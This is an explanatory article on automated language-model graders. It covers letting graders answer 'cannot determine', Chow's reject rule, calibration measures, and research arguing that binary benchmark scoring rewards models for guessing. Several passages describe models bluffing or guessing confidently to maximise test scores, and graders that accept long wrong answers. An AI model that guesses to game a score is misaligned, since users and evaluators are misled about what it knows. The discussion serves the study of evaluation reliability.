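# Letting automated graders answer "cannot determine": abstention, overconfidence and calibration in language-model judgements

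## What a grader decides, and what "cannot determine" means

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have far more output to check than people can read, so they give much of the checking to another language model, called a grader. The research literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The grader reads another system's output and returns a verdict: "correct" or "incorrect", a preference for answer A over answer B, or a score. Ordinary computer code can do the grading when only one exact string of text is acceptable, and human experts can do it when time and money allow. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends code wherever it suffices, model graders where the task needs more flexibility, and limited use of human experts to check the other two.

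A grader usually has to return a verdict on every item, even when it has no evidence to base one on. Some graders can instead abstain by replying "cannot determine" or "unknown". The right response to such a reply depends on why the grader abstained.

### One grading call

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints the full prompt used to grade answers to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The grader receives the question, the reference answer "Wout Weghorst", and a candidate answer from the tested model, such as "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game". Under the prompt's rubric, a candidate answer is CORRECT if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it,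 INCORRECT if it contradicts the reference answer, however tentatively, and NOT_ATTEMPTED if it neither gives the reference answer in full nor contradicts it. The prompt ends by telling the grader to return only the letter A (CORRECT), B (INCORRECT) or C (NOT_ATTEMPTED). For this candidate answer, the grader returns A.

This works well on the whole. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, a hundred for each letter, and disagreed with two. The questions make grading easier because each had to have a single, indisputable answer. Another check went less well. A human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers read those 56 by hand and found that the grader had misgraded 15, although nothing in its output distinguished those 15 verdicts from the other 41.

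The SimpleQA grader faces a forced choice, because every letter it can return is a substantive finding about the candidate answer. This is mostly harmless when the grader has a reference answer, but none is available when nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The table shows an invented variant of the football item without a reference answer, once as a forced choice and once with an option to abstain.

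| Part of the call | Forced choice | With a "cannot determine" option |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in 2022? | The same |
| Reference answer | None | None |
| Candidate answer | "Virgil van Dijk" | The same |
| Rubric | Correct if it names the scorer; incorrect if it names anyone else; not attempted if it names nobody | The same, plus: cannot determine if there is no sound basis for choosing |
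| Verdict from a grader with no knowledge of the match | "Correct" or "incorrect", by guesswork | "Cannot determine" |

Letting a grader abstain takes a small change to the prompt. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for graders that handle images as well as text, includes an experiment in which the only change to the scoring prompt was to let the grader return "N/A" for material it could not properly assess. The paper excludes those items from the scores and reports their share separately. Anthropic likewise advises developers to let a grader return "Unknown" when it lacks information, but this advice comes from practice, and the company reports no experiment on it.

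### Who abstained when the grade is "not attempted"

The SimpleQA label "not attempted" (the letter C) means that the tested model abstained, not the grader. If the model replies "I don't know", a grade of C is a firm verdict that the reply contains no answer.

The distinction matters when reading published figures. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set down to 1,000 cleaner questions, of which Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%. These percentages describe the answering models; the grader returned a verdict on every answer from both. The three labels remain in use, for instance in the grading prompt of *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a grader only to decide whether another model's reply is an abstention. The grader was right on 88% of a sample labelled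 by people, so even detecting abstention involves some error.

Haas and colleagues exposed some of that doubt by running the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each answer, with a setting that makes its output more random, and reading the answers on which its verdicts differed most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The candidate answer was that the show gives no exact number, though he had clearly been there a long time. This could be read as a refusal to answer or as a false claim about the show. The grader's label changed from run to run, but any single run produced only one letter, with no sign of this variation.

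### Three reasons to withhold a verdict

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and groups the reasons for it by whether they concern the query, the model or human values. In its formal version, x is the query and y is the response the model would otherwise give. Three scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how answerable the query is, a(x), how confident the model is in its response, c(x, y), and how well the query and response accord with human values, h. The system abstains outright if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For cases in between, the system's designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a set of cut-offs.

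The survey is about chatbots, but it also applies to grading if we treat the whole grading call as the query and the verdict as the response. Human values then matter little. A grader might refuse to process a candidate answer about picking locks, but the refusal would only leave a verdict missing from the data, with no indication of whether the answer was right. The query perspective is too broad for grading because Wen and colleagues group missing context with ambiguous wording, and the two need different fixes. This leaves three separate reasons a grader may be unable to decide: the grader lacks the knowledge, the item lacks the information, or the criterion allows more than one reading.

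*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adopts the survey's scheme and illustrates it with pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is clearly worded, but no model can know the answer because the novel does not exist, whereas the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. The second pair is a slightly awkward example of ignorance, because even a better model could not name the author, while most gaps in graders' knowledge are easier to fill.

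Suppose the question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the candidate answer is "Michio Sugeno", and the grader has no reference answer. The item is sound and the answer is right, so a grader that has learned the fact can confirm it. A grader that has not should abstain, and the remedy is a better grader. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has a small, cheap model grade first and passes an item to a stronger one when the small model's confidence is below a cut-off.

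A grader's own knowledge can affect its judgement even when it is given the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to judge by the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, largely because it rejected candidate answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models did not consistently do better, but a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering did far better than the version that does not.

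A stronger grader does not help when the evidence is missing. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) whose final message is that it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation, and no grader, human or model, can determine this from the conversation alone. The grader needs the database record. For some questions no such evidence is available, as with the survey's question about the fastest form of transport in 2050.

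The remaining reason, and the one developers most easily overlook, is an unclear rubric, which can leave the grader without a verdict even when it has all the facts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal question answering, the grader marked 10.8% of GPT-4o's answers incorrect where human raters called them correct; the opposite error occurred in 0.9% of cases. Some of the disputed answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Whether such an answer is correct depends on whether "correct" means "free of error" or "complete", so the remedy is a rubric that specifies which.

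Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer where some margin made sense, because the grader's verdicts had been unstable on answers that were close but not exact, such as 180 stars an hour where the reference answer was 200. A candidate figure of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, against a true figure of 8,282, went from incorrect to correct once the range ran from 8,199 to 8,365. They also changed how the prompt treats hedging. The original prompt listed a reply offering three alternative pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters as INCORRECT; the new prompt lists almost the same reply as NOT_ATTEMPTED. No extra knowledge or evidence could have settled which label was right, so somebody had to choose. Anthropic's test for a well-made task is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, though on some matters careful people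 still disagree under any rubric.

### Confidence and coverage in ten verdicts

A grader's confidence is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, meant to be the probability that its verdict is right. A verdict is right if it agrees with a reference label, which is usually a human majority's verdict or a known answer. Researchers obtain the confidence by asking the model to state it, by reading the probability the model assigns to the letter it returns, or by running the same call many times and counting how often the same verdict comes back. Here are ten invented verdicts.

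| Item | Grader's verdict | Reference label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 80% |
| 2 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 80% |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | 80% |
| 4 | Correct | Incorrect | 80% |
| 5 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 80% |
| 6 | Correct | Incorrect | 60% |
| 7 | Correct | Correct | 60% |
| 8 | Incorrect | Correct | 60% |
| 9 | Correct | Incorrect | 60% |
| 10 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 60% |

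Calibration is the agreement between a grader's confidence and how often it is right. This grader is calibrated at 80% confidence, where four of its five verdicts are right, but overconfident at 60%, where only two of five are. Five verdicts are far too few to establish either point in practice, and formulas exist for summarising the gap between confidence and accuracy over a large sample. Wei and colleagues asked question-answering models to give a percentage confidence with each answer and found that the models consistently overstated their chances of being right.

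Coverage is the share of items on which the grader gives a verdict, here ten out of ten. Four of the ten verdicts are wrong. Jung and colleagues have the grader abstain whenever its confidence is below an adjustable threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the grader abstains on items 6 to 10, which removes three wrong verdicts and two right ones, and coverage falls to 50%. The selective error rate, the share of wrong verdicts among those the grader still gives, is then one in five.

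The selective error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. Haas and colleagues report similar accuracy on attempted questions for two answering models, 54.1% for Claude Opus 4 and 55.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude attempted about a third of the questions and Gemini nearly all of them.

A threshold also works only if the grader's confidence varies with the difficulty of the item. If the grader in the table had reported 90% on all ten items, the 70% rule would never have applied. If it had reported 60% on all ten, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because it got six right, but its confidence would not have helped identify the four errors.

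### Pretraining and post-training

A grader's confidence depends partly on its training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), training it towards the responses that people or other models prefer (preference optimisation), and rewarding it for outputs that score well (reinforcement learning).

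Wen and colleagues' survey found no research on abstention during pretraining. Most of the training research it covers concerns post-training, where a common method is to replace a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train on the result. The survey cites 2024 experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Brahman and colleagues in which this supervised training made models refuse more questions they should have answered. Adding a "cannot determine" option to a grading prompt gives the grader another possible reply but involves no training, so it doesn't change the grader's underlying tendency to answer.

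## Theory: when abstaining is the better answer, and why scoring rewards guessing

A grader that may answer "cannot determine" needs a rule for when to do so, one that takes into account how likely a verdict is to be right and how bad a wrong one would be. C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and can reject an input instead of sorting it. The same arithmetic applies to language models. However, most prominent tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so a model that follows Chow's rule scores worse on them than it would by guessing.

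### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Chow's rule is to answer when p is above this threshold, t, and abstain when p is below it.

With a penalty of 3 points, t is 0.75. A model that is 60% likely to be right would earn 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it would earn 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

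An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should again answer only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the first one. If t is 0.75, for example, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. An error penalty of L therefore creates the same incentive as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining.

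Suppose the 3-point penalty applies to the ten invented verdicts from the previous section, five at 80% confidence and five at 60%. A grader that returned all ten would get six right and four wrong, and score 6 − 12 = −6. A grader that followed Chow's rule would return only the five at 80%, get four right and one wrong, and score 4 − 3 = 1. Chow's rule withholds the least reliable verdicts first, so no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer abstentions.

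### When a wrong pass costs more than a wrong fail

So far we have treated all wrong verdicts as equally bad, but one of a grader's two kinds of mistake is often more harmful than the other. For example, passing a faulty program may be much worse than rejecting a sound one.

Suppose a wrong pass carries a penalty of 10, a wrong fail a penalty of 2, and an abstention a penalty of 1 for the human check it requires. Let q be the probability that the candidate answer is correct. The expected penalty is then 10(1 − q) for passing the answer, 2q for failing it and 1 for abstaining. Passing has the lowest expected penalty when q is above 0.9, and failing has the lowest when q is below 0.5. The grader should abstain when q is between 0.5 and 0.9.

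| Probability that the answer is correct | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of abstaining | Best choice | Best forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 85% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | Abstain | Pass |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Abstain | Fail |
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1 | Fail | Fail |

A single confidence threshold can't reproduce these choices, because a pass needs 90% confidence and a fail only 50%. If the grader could not abstain, it should switch from fail to pass when it is about 83% confident that a pass is correct, where either verdict costs 1.67 on average. If a human check cost more than that, the grader should never abstain.

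This all assumes that the grader estimates q correctly. If it puts q at 95% when the true value is 80%, it will pass the answer at an average penalty of 2, twice the penalty for abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested classifiers on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a grader, that would mean setting separate pass and fail thresholds based partly on its record on items with known labels.

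### How pretraining leads to guessing

More than fifty years after Chow's paper, language models still answer questions that they have almost no chance of getting right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

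That preprint tries to explain such "hallucinations", which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI. The four argue that pretraining produces guesses and that the usual scoring of models gives developers little reason to remove them.

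The argument about pretraining starts from a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The argument also assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors. A pretrained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

The same model can also act as a judge. Its test consists half of valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half of errors picked at random. It has to label each one valid or invalid, a task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". The model needs no further training for this: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Its share of wrong labels is err_iiv. Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

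err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when every truth has many false alternatives, as a birthday has 364. The last term, δ, is a loose measure of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the true text. When both terms are small, a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from errors must generate errors at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate.

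Suppose a model has learned nothing about a group of people's birthdays and gives every date the same probability. Each statement's probability is slightly below the cut-off, so the model labels them all invalid and is wrong about the valid half of the test. Doubling that error rate of one half gives 1, and δ is 0. If "I don't know" is left out of the set, the theorem puts the error rate for generated dates at 1 − 1/364 or more, about 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

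The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test contains each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test counts it. The valid statements that the judge rejects make up some share of the true text, and a model with a small δ puts nearly the same share of its own output below the cut-off. Valid statements can fill little of that share because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must fill the rest.

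Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the penalty. A model trained to a minimum should therefore have a δ close to zero.

The theorem allows for models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks it against several. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, although it labels every other valid statement invalid. Its misclassification term is close to 1, but so is δ, and the two cancel. A model that has learned the true distribution perfectly also makes no errors, because that distribution assigns them zero probability. It also labels nearly every statement correctly, so the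 lower bound on its error rate is close to zero. The theorem concerns the models in between, which imitate their training text well but were trained on only part of what is true.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never read, because birthdays follow no pattern. Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version states that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

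The errors fall on facts the model has never seen, rather than on facts that appear once, which it can memorise. The share of one-off facts is useful for estimating how common the unseen ones are. In this method, which goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of the examples so far have been one-offs, the chance that the next example will be new is also about a fifth. No training method helps with the unseen dates, because nothing in the training data depends on them. The proof can therefore treat them as if they were drawn at random after training.

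The 20% figure is a share of training examples, not of people, so a celebrity's birthday that appears a thousand times counts as a thousand examples. The exact bound subtracts three terms from this share: δ, a small term for the number of wrong dates, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is nearly 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is less than 8%, even if δ is zero. With a hundred million examples, it is about 18%.

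Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the lower bound. It memorises every fact it has seen. For facts it hasn't seen, it replies "I don't know" exactly as often as the source of the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would therefore not solve the problem, since the model would learn how often writers say they don't know, which need not match the gaps in its own knowledge.

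Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns have since largely confirmed the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. They also note that models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' sites, personal pages and reference lists. They suggest that neural networks are poor at storing titles, a different cause of hallucination that the count of one-off facts does not measure.

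### The grader's own question

A grader that checks a candidate answer without a reference is also answering the question "Is this valid?" Theorem 1 therefore connects how well a model writes with how well it judges. A calibrated model that rarely generates errors must do well on the test, though a model that generates many errors may still judge well.

The test is also easier than most grading. Its errors are random, while a grader usually sees plausible errors from another language model, some of which the grader might have made itself. The theorem's judge uses the probability of a statement directly, whereas most graders write out a verdict. However, a grader that has a reference answer or a database record does not have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

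The theory applies more directly to a grader that lacks the evidence it needs. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result, Theorem 4, for multiple-choice questions with one right option and no way to abstain. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that models of the given type can reach. Their example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete a sentence that begins "She lost it" or "He lost it" and ends "completely out of". The two words before the choice are "out of" in both cases, so the model is wrong at least half the time. A forced-choice grader is in the same position if half of an agent's claimed flight bookings are real and the grader cannot see the airline's database.

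However, a grader that doesn't know the fact can still have good grounds for a verdict. If it knows that a candidate birthday is a random guess, it can be 99.7% sure the date is wrong. If the date comes from a system that gets 70% of birthdays right, q is about 70%, and under the values in the table above the grader should abstain.

### Why guessing wins under binary scoring

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where pretraining leaves it guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. They call scoring binary if every answer gets 1 or 0 and every abstention gets 0. Their Observation 1 is that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes.

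Guessing beats abstaining under this scoring because one of the plausible responses must be right and there are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above zero. That response scores more than zero on average, while abstaining scores zero. In Chow's rule, L and t are both 0. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". A grader has a much stronger incentive to guess. If a test of graders treats an abstention as a wrong verdict, tossing a coin between "correct" and "incorrect" scores half a point per item on average.

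Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the previous section, show that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the set. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. o4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. A model that always abstained would beat both with 0, though neither model was told of any penalty for errors.

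The researchers examined ten benchmarks (standard tests) from four popular leaderboards to find out how common binary scoring is. The table groups them by scoring method.

| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer, as judged by a language model | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
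| Multiple choice, or equivalence as judged by a language model | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks that the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests on a code change | SWE-bench | None |
| Scores from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even the partial credit in WildBench may favour guessing. A response that does not help the user, which would include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade at least some responses, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which also rewards bluffing.

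The survey is small, dates from June 2025, and covers what leaderboards feature, not everything developers measure. HELM, the framework behind one of the four leaderboards, includes a bias test in its safety section on which "I don't know" is often the right answer. The survey shows that the best-known scores of the time gave almost no credit for abstaining, but it cannot show how much those scores shaped the models. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA, although abstaining would have lowered its score on nearly every prominent benchmark, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to guess.

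### Stating the score in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the text of each question includes the scoring rule. In the preprint's version, the model is told that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, that "I don't know" scores zero, and that it should answer only if its confidence is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the preprint misprints the second as 2). At a threshold of 0, the model is told to make its best guess.

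Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams in India use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates in those exams know the rules, whereas most earlier tests of language models applied the penalty without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores better than one that guesses only if the penalty is high enough, and developers have no agreed way to choose between the two. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. GPT-5-mini could evidently adjust. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it reduced its abstentions to 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. The paper also reports a test on four larger models, in which stating the rubric made a method for reducing hallucinations beneficial at every penalty.

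The size of the penalty matters particularly for graders. Anthropic's "net score", which Kalai and colleagues cite as a recent example, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets a confidence threshold of 50%. That discourages answers that are probably wrong on questions with many possible answers. But when a grader chooses between two verdicts, the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so this penalty would never give the grader a reason to abstain. An open rubric for a two-way grader needs a penalty above 1 or, better, separate penalties for a wrong pass and a wrong fail.

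### Assumptions and objections

The theorems about pretraining do not apply directly to finished chatbots, because post-training can change the probabilities that δ depends on. A chatbot that abstained whenever it was unsure would have a large δ, since it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters for grading, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gave with 80% confidence were right.

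Hallucinations are not inevitable, as is often claimed, because a system can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. A model doesn't need to be large to abstain well. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can say so, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

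Observation 1 is mathematically certain, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the scoring and wants a high score. A language model acquires such a strategy only if training rewards it or if developers choose between models by their scores. Kalai and colleagues argue, without measuring the effect, that developers do choose this way, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Experiments that vary the training reward give more direct evidence of how scoring affects models than a survey of benchmarks can.

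Better search tools would not remove the incentive to guess either, because some questions have no findable answer and binary scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails. The authors acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so performance under an open rubric may not predict behaviour in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers, requests for clarification and the difference between minor and dangerous errors.

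Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but spoil the experience of using a chatbot. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports Xing's conclusion that AI companies would therefore have no economic incentive to adopt them. An open rubric partly meets this objection, because the threshold can be set low when users prefer a guess. The objection is also weaker for graders, because their verdicts go mostly to developers, who can send an undetermined item to a person or a stronger model and account for that cost when setting the threshold.

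## How to measure whether a grader's confidence can be trusted

Chow's rule depends on the probability that a verdict is right, which nobody can observe directly. Developers instead use a confidence number from the grader and check it on items with reference labels. They need to check both its calibration and its ranking, which is good if wrong verdicts tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A grader can have either property without the other, and abstention removes errors efficiently only if the ranking is good.

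### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the grader for one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had graders pick the better of two outputs and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. This takes one call and works with any model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, instead asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the candidate answer is correct, which is the q of the previous section. A q of 0.2 means 80% confidence in the verdict "incorrect", so a developer who read q as confidence in the verdict would send the grader's most confident rejections for review.

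Stated confidence is often too high or bunched on round numbers, according to earlier studies cited in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Bunching leaves few places to set a threshold. Some replies contain no usable number, up to 21% for one of the graders that Afrin and Shihab tested, and they counted such replies as 0.5. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option questions and scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused the hardest questions look better than they were.

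Token probabilities give a finer number. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. For a choice between A and B with logits l_A and l_B, Tian and colleagues compute

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

and take the larger of p(A) and p(B) as the confidence. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, the confidence in A is 88%. This also takes one call, but the provider has to disclose token probabilities, and Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, note that many commercial providers do not. They add that the probabilities exceed 0.999 when the grader replies in JSON, a structured data format, which makes them nearly useless for telling verdicts apart. A grader that reasons before its verdict presents a similar difficulty, because the reasoning has usually named the winner by the time the model writes the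 letter.

Published results need careful reading here, because papers use the same term for different procedures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes one paper whose "token probability" covers the whole response and another whose "label probability" is a frequency over ten samples. A stated number and token probabilities can also work together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks at the point where a model has written "0." and is about to write the next digit, d, of its stated confidence. The formula averages over all ten digits, using the midpoint of each range:

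c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives 8 and 9 equal probability, c is 0.90.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True), a confidence measure that requires two calls and access to token probabilities. The model proposes an answer in the first call and judges whether that answer is true in the second. The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence. The estimate improved when the model also saw several of its own sampled answers, which requires extra calls. A grader that marks another system's answer "correct" or "incorrect" is answering almost the same question as in the second call, so the token probability of its verdict is close to a P(True) for the candidate answer.

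Developers who can see only a grader's text output can repeat the call and measure how often the verdicts agree. Tian and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs vary, and used the share of runs that returned the majority verdict as the confidence. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried between 5 and 30 samples and also settled on ten at 0.7. They estimate that such methods usually cost 10 to 20 times as much as a single call. However, agreement measures stability, and a grader that makes the same mistake consistently will repeat it in all ten runs. Ten runs also give a coarse scale. If a grader returns A 95% of the time, all ten runs will return A about 60% of the time, giving a confidence of 100%.

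When a grader compares two answers, a further check is to swap their order. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied JEV, a commercial grader that returns a probability for each option and no text. They presented each pair both ways round and averaged the results. If p₁(x, y) is the probability given to the first answer shown when x comes before y, the averaged probability that A is better is

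p̄(A) = ½ × [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

If a grader gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, combining its confidence across both orders gives 50%. This is correct because the grader has shown no preference between the answers themselves. The method takes two calls and works with stated or token probabilities.

### The confusion-based method

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a grader keeps its verdict after reading an argument for a different one. Their method applies to any grading task with a fixed list of n options and has four steps.

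1. For each option, the developer tells the grader to be convinced that this option is correct and to write an assessment supporting it. This produces n assessments, most of them arguing for a wrong verdict.
2. The developer pairs every assessment with every option, which makes n² prompts. Each prompt presents the assessment as the grader's own earlier reasoning and one option as its final answer.
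3. The grader processes each prompt, and the developer records p_ij, the token probability of option i after the assessment written for option j. These numbers fill a table, the "confusion matrix", with a row for each option.
4. The developer averages each row, u_i = (1/n) × Σ_j p_ij, and compares the averages with a threshold, α. The verdict gets the label "low uncertainty" if exactly one row reaches α and that row belongs to the option the grader originally chose. Otherwise it gets "high uncertainty".

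Suppose the options are "correct" and "incorrect", and α is 0.7. If "correct" gets a probability of 0.98 after the favourable assessment and 0.90 after the unfavourable one, its row averages 0.94. If the "incorrect" row averages 0.06, a grader that chose "correct" gets the label "low uncertainty". A grader that follows whatever it has just read might give each option 0.97 after a favourable assessment and 0.05 after an unfavourable one. Both rows would average 0.51, and the grader would get the label "high uncertainty".

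The method needs token probabilities and n + n² calls on top of the original verdict, or 6 for two options and 30 for a five-point scale. Wagner and colleagues tried it with three open models on five datasets. With Llama-3-70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 78% of all verdicts matched the human label, compared with 91% of the low-uncertainty verdicts and 50% of the rest. Those figures imply that about two thirds of the verdicts had low uncertainty, and that abstaining on the others would have cut the error rate from 22% to 9%. On news summaries the same model's accuracy was 25% overall and 26% on low-uncertainty verdicts, so the uncertainty rating barely helped. On another dataset the low-uncertainty verdicts of all three models were always right, but they made up less than a tenth of the total.

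These results are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each dataset and model. The label is not a probability, so it cannot be checked for calibration, but it can still be used to decide when the grader should abstain.

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text | 1 |
| Token probability of the verdict | Token probabilities | 1 |
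| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Text and control of the temperature | About 10 |
| Swapped answer order | A stated or token probability for each order | 2 |
| Confusion-based method | Token probabilities | n + n², plus the verdict |
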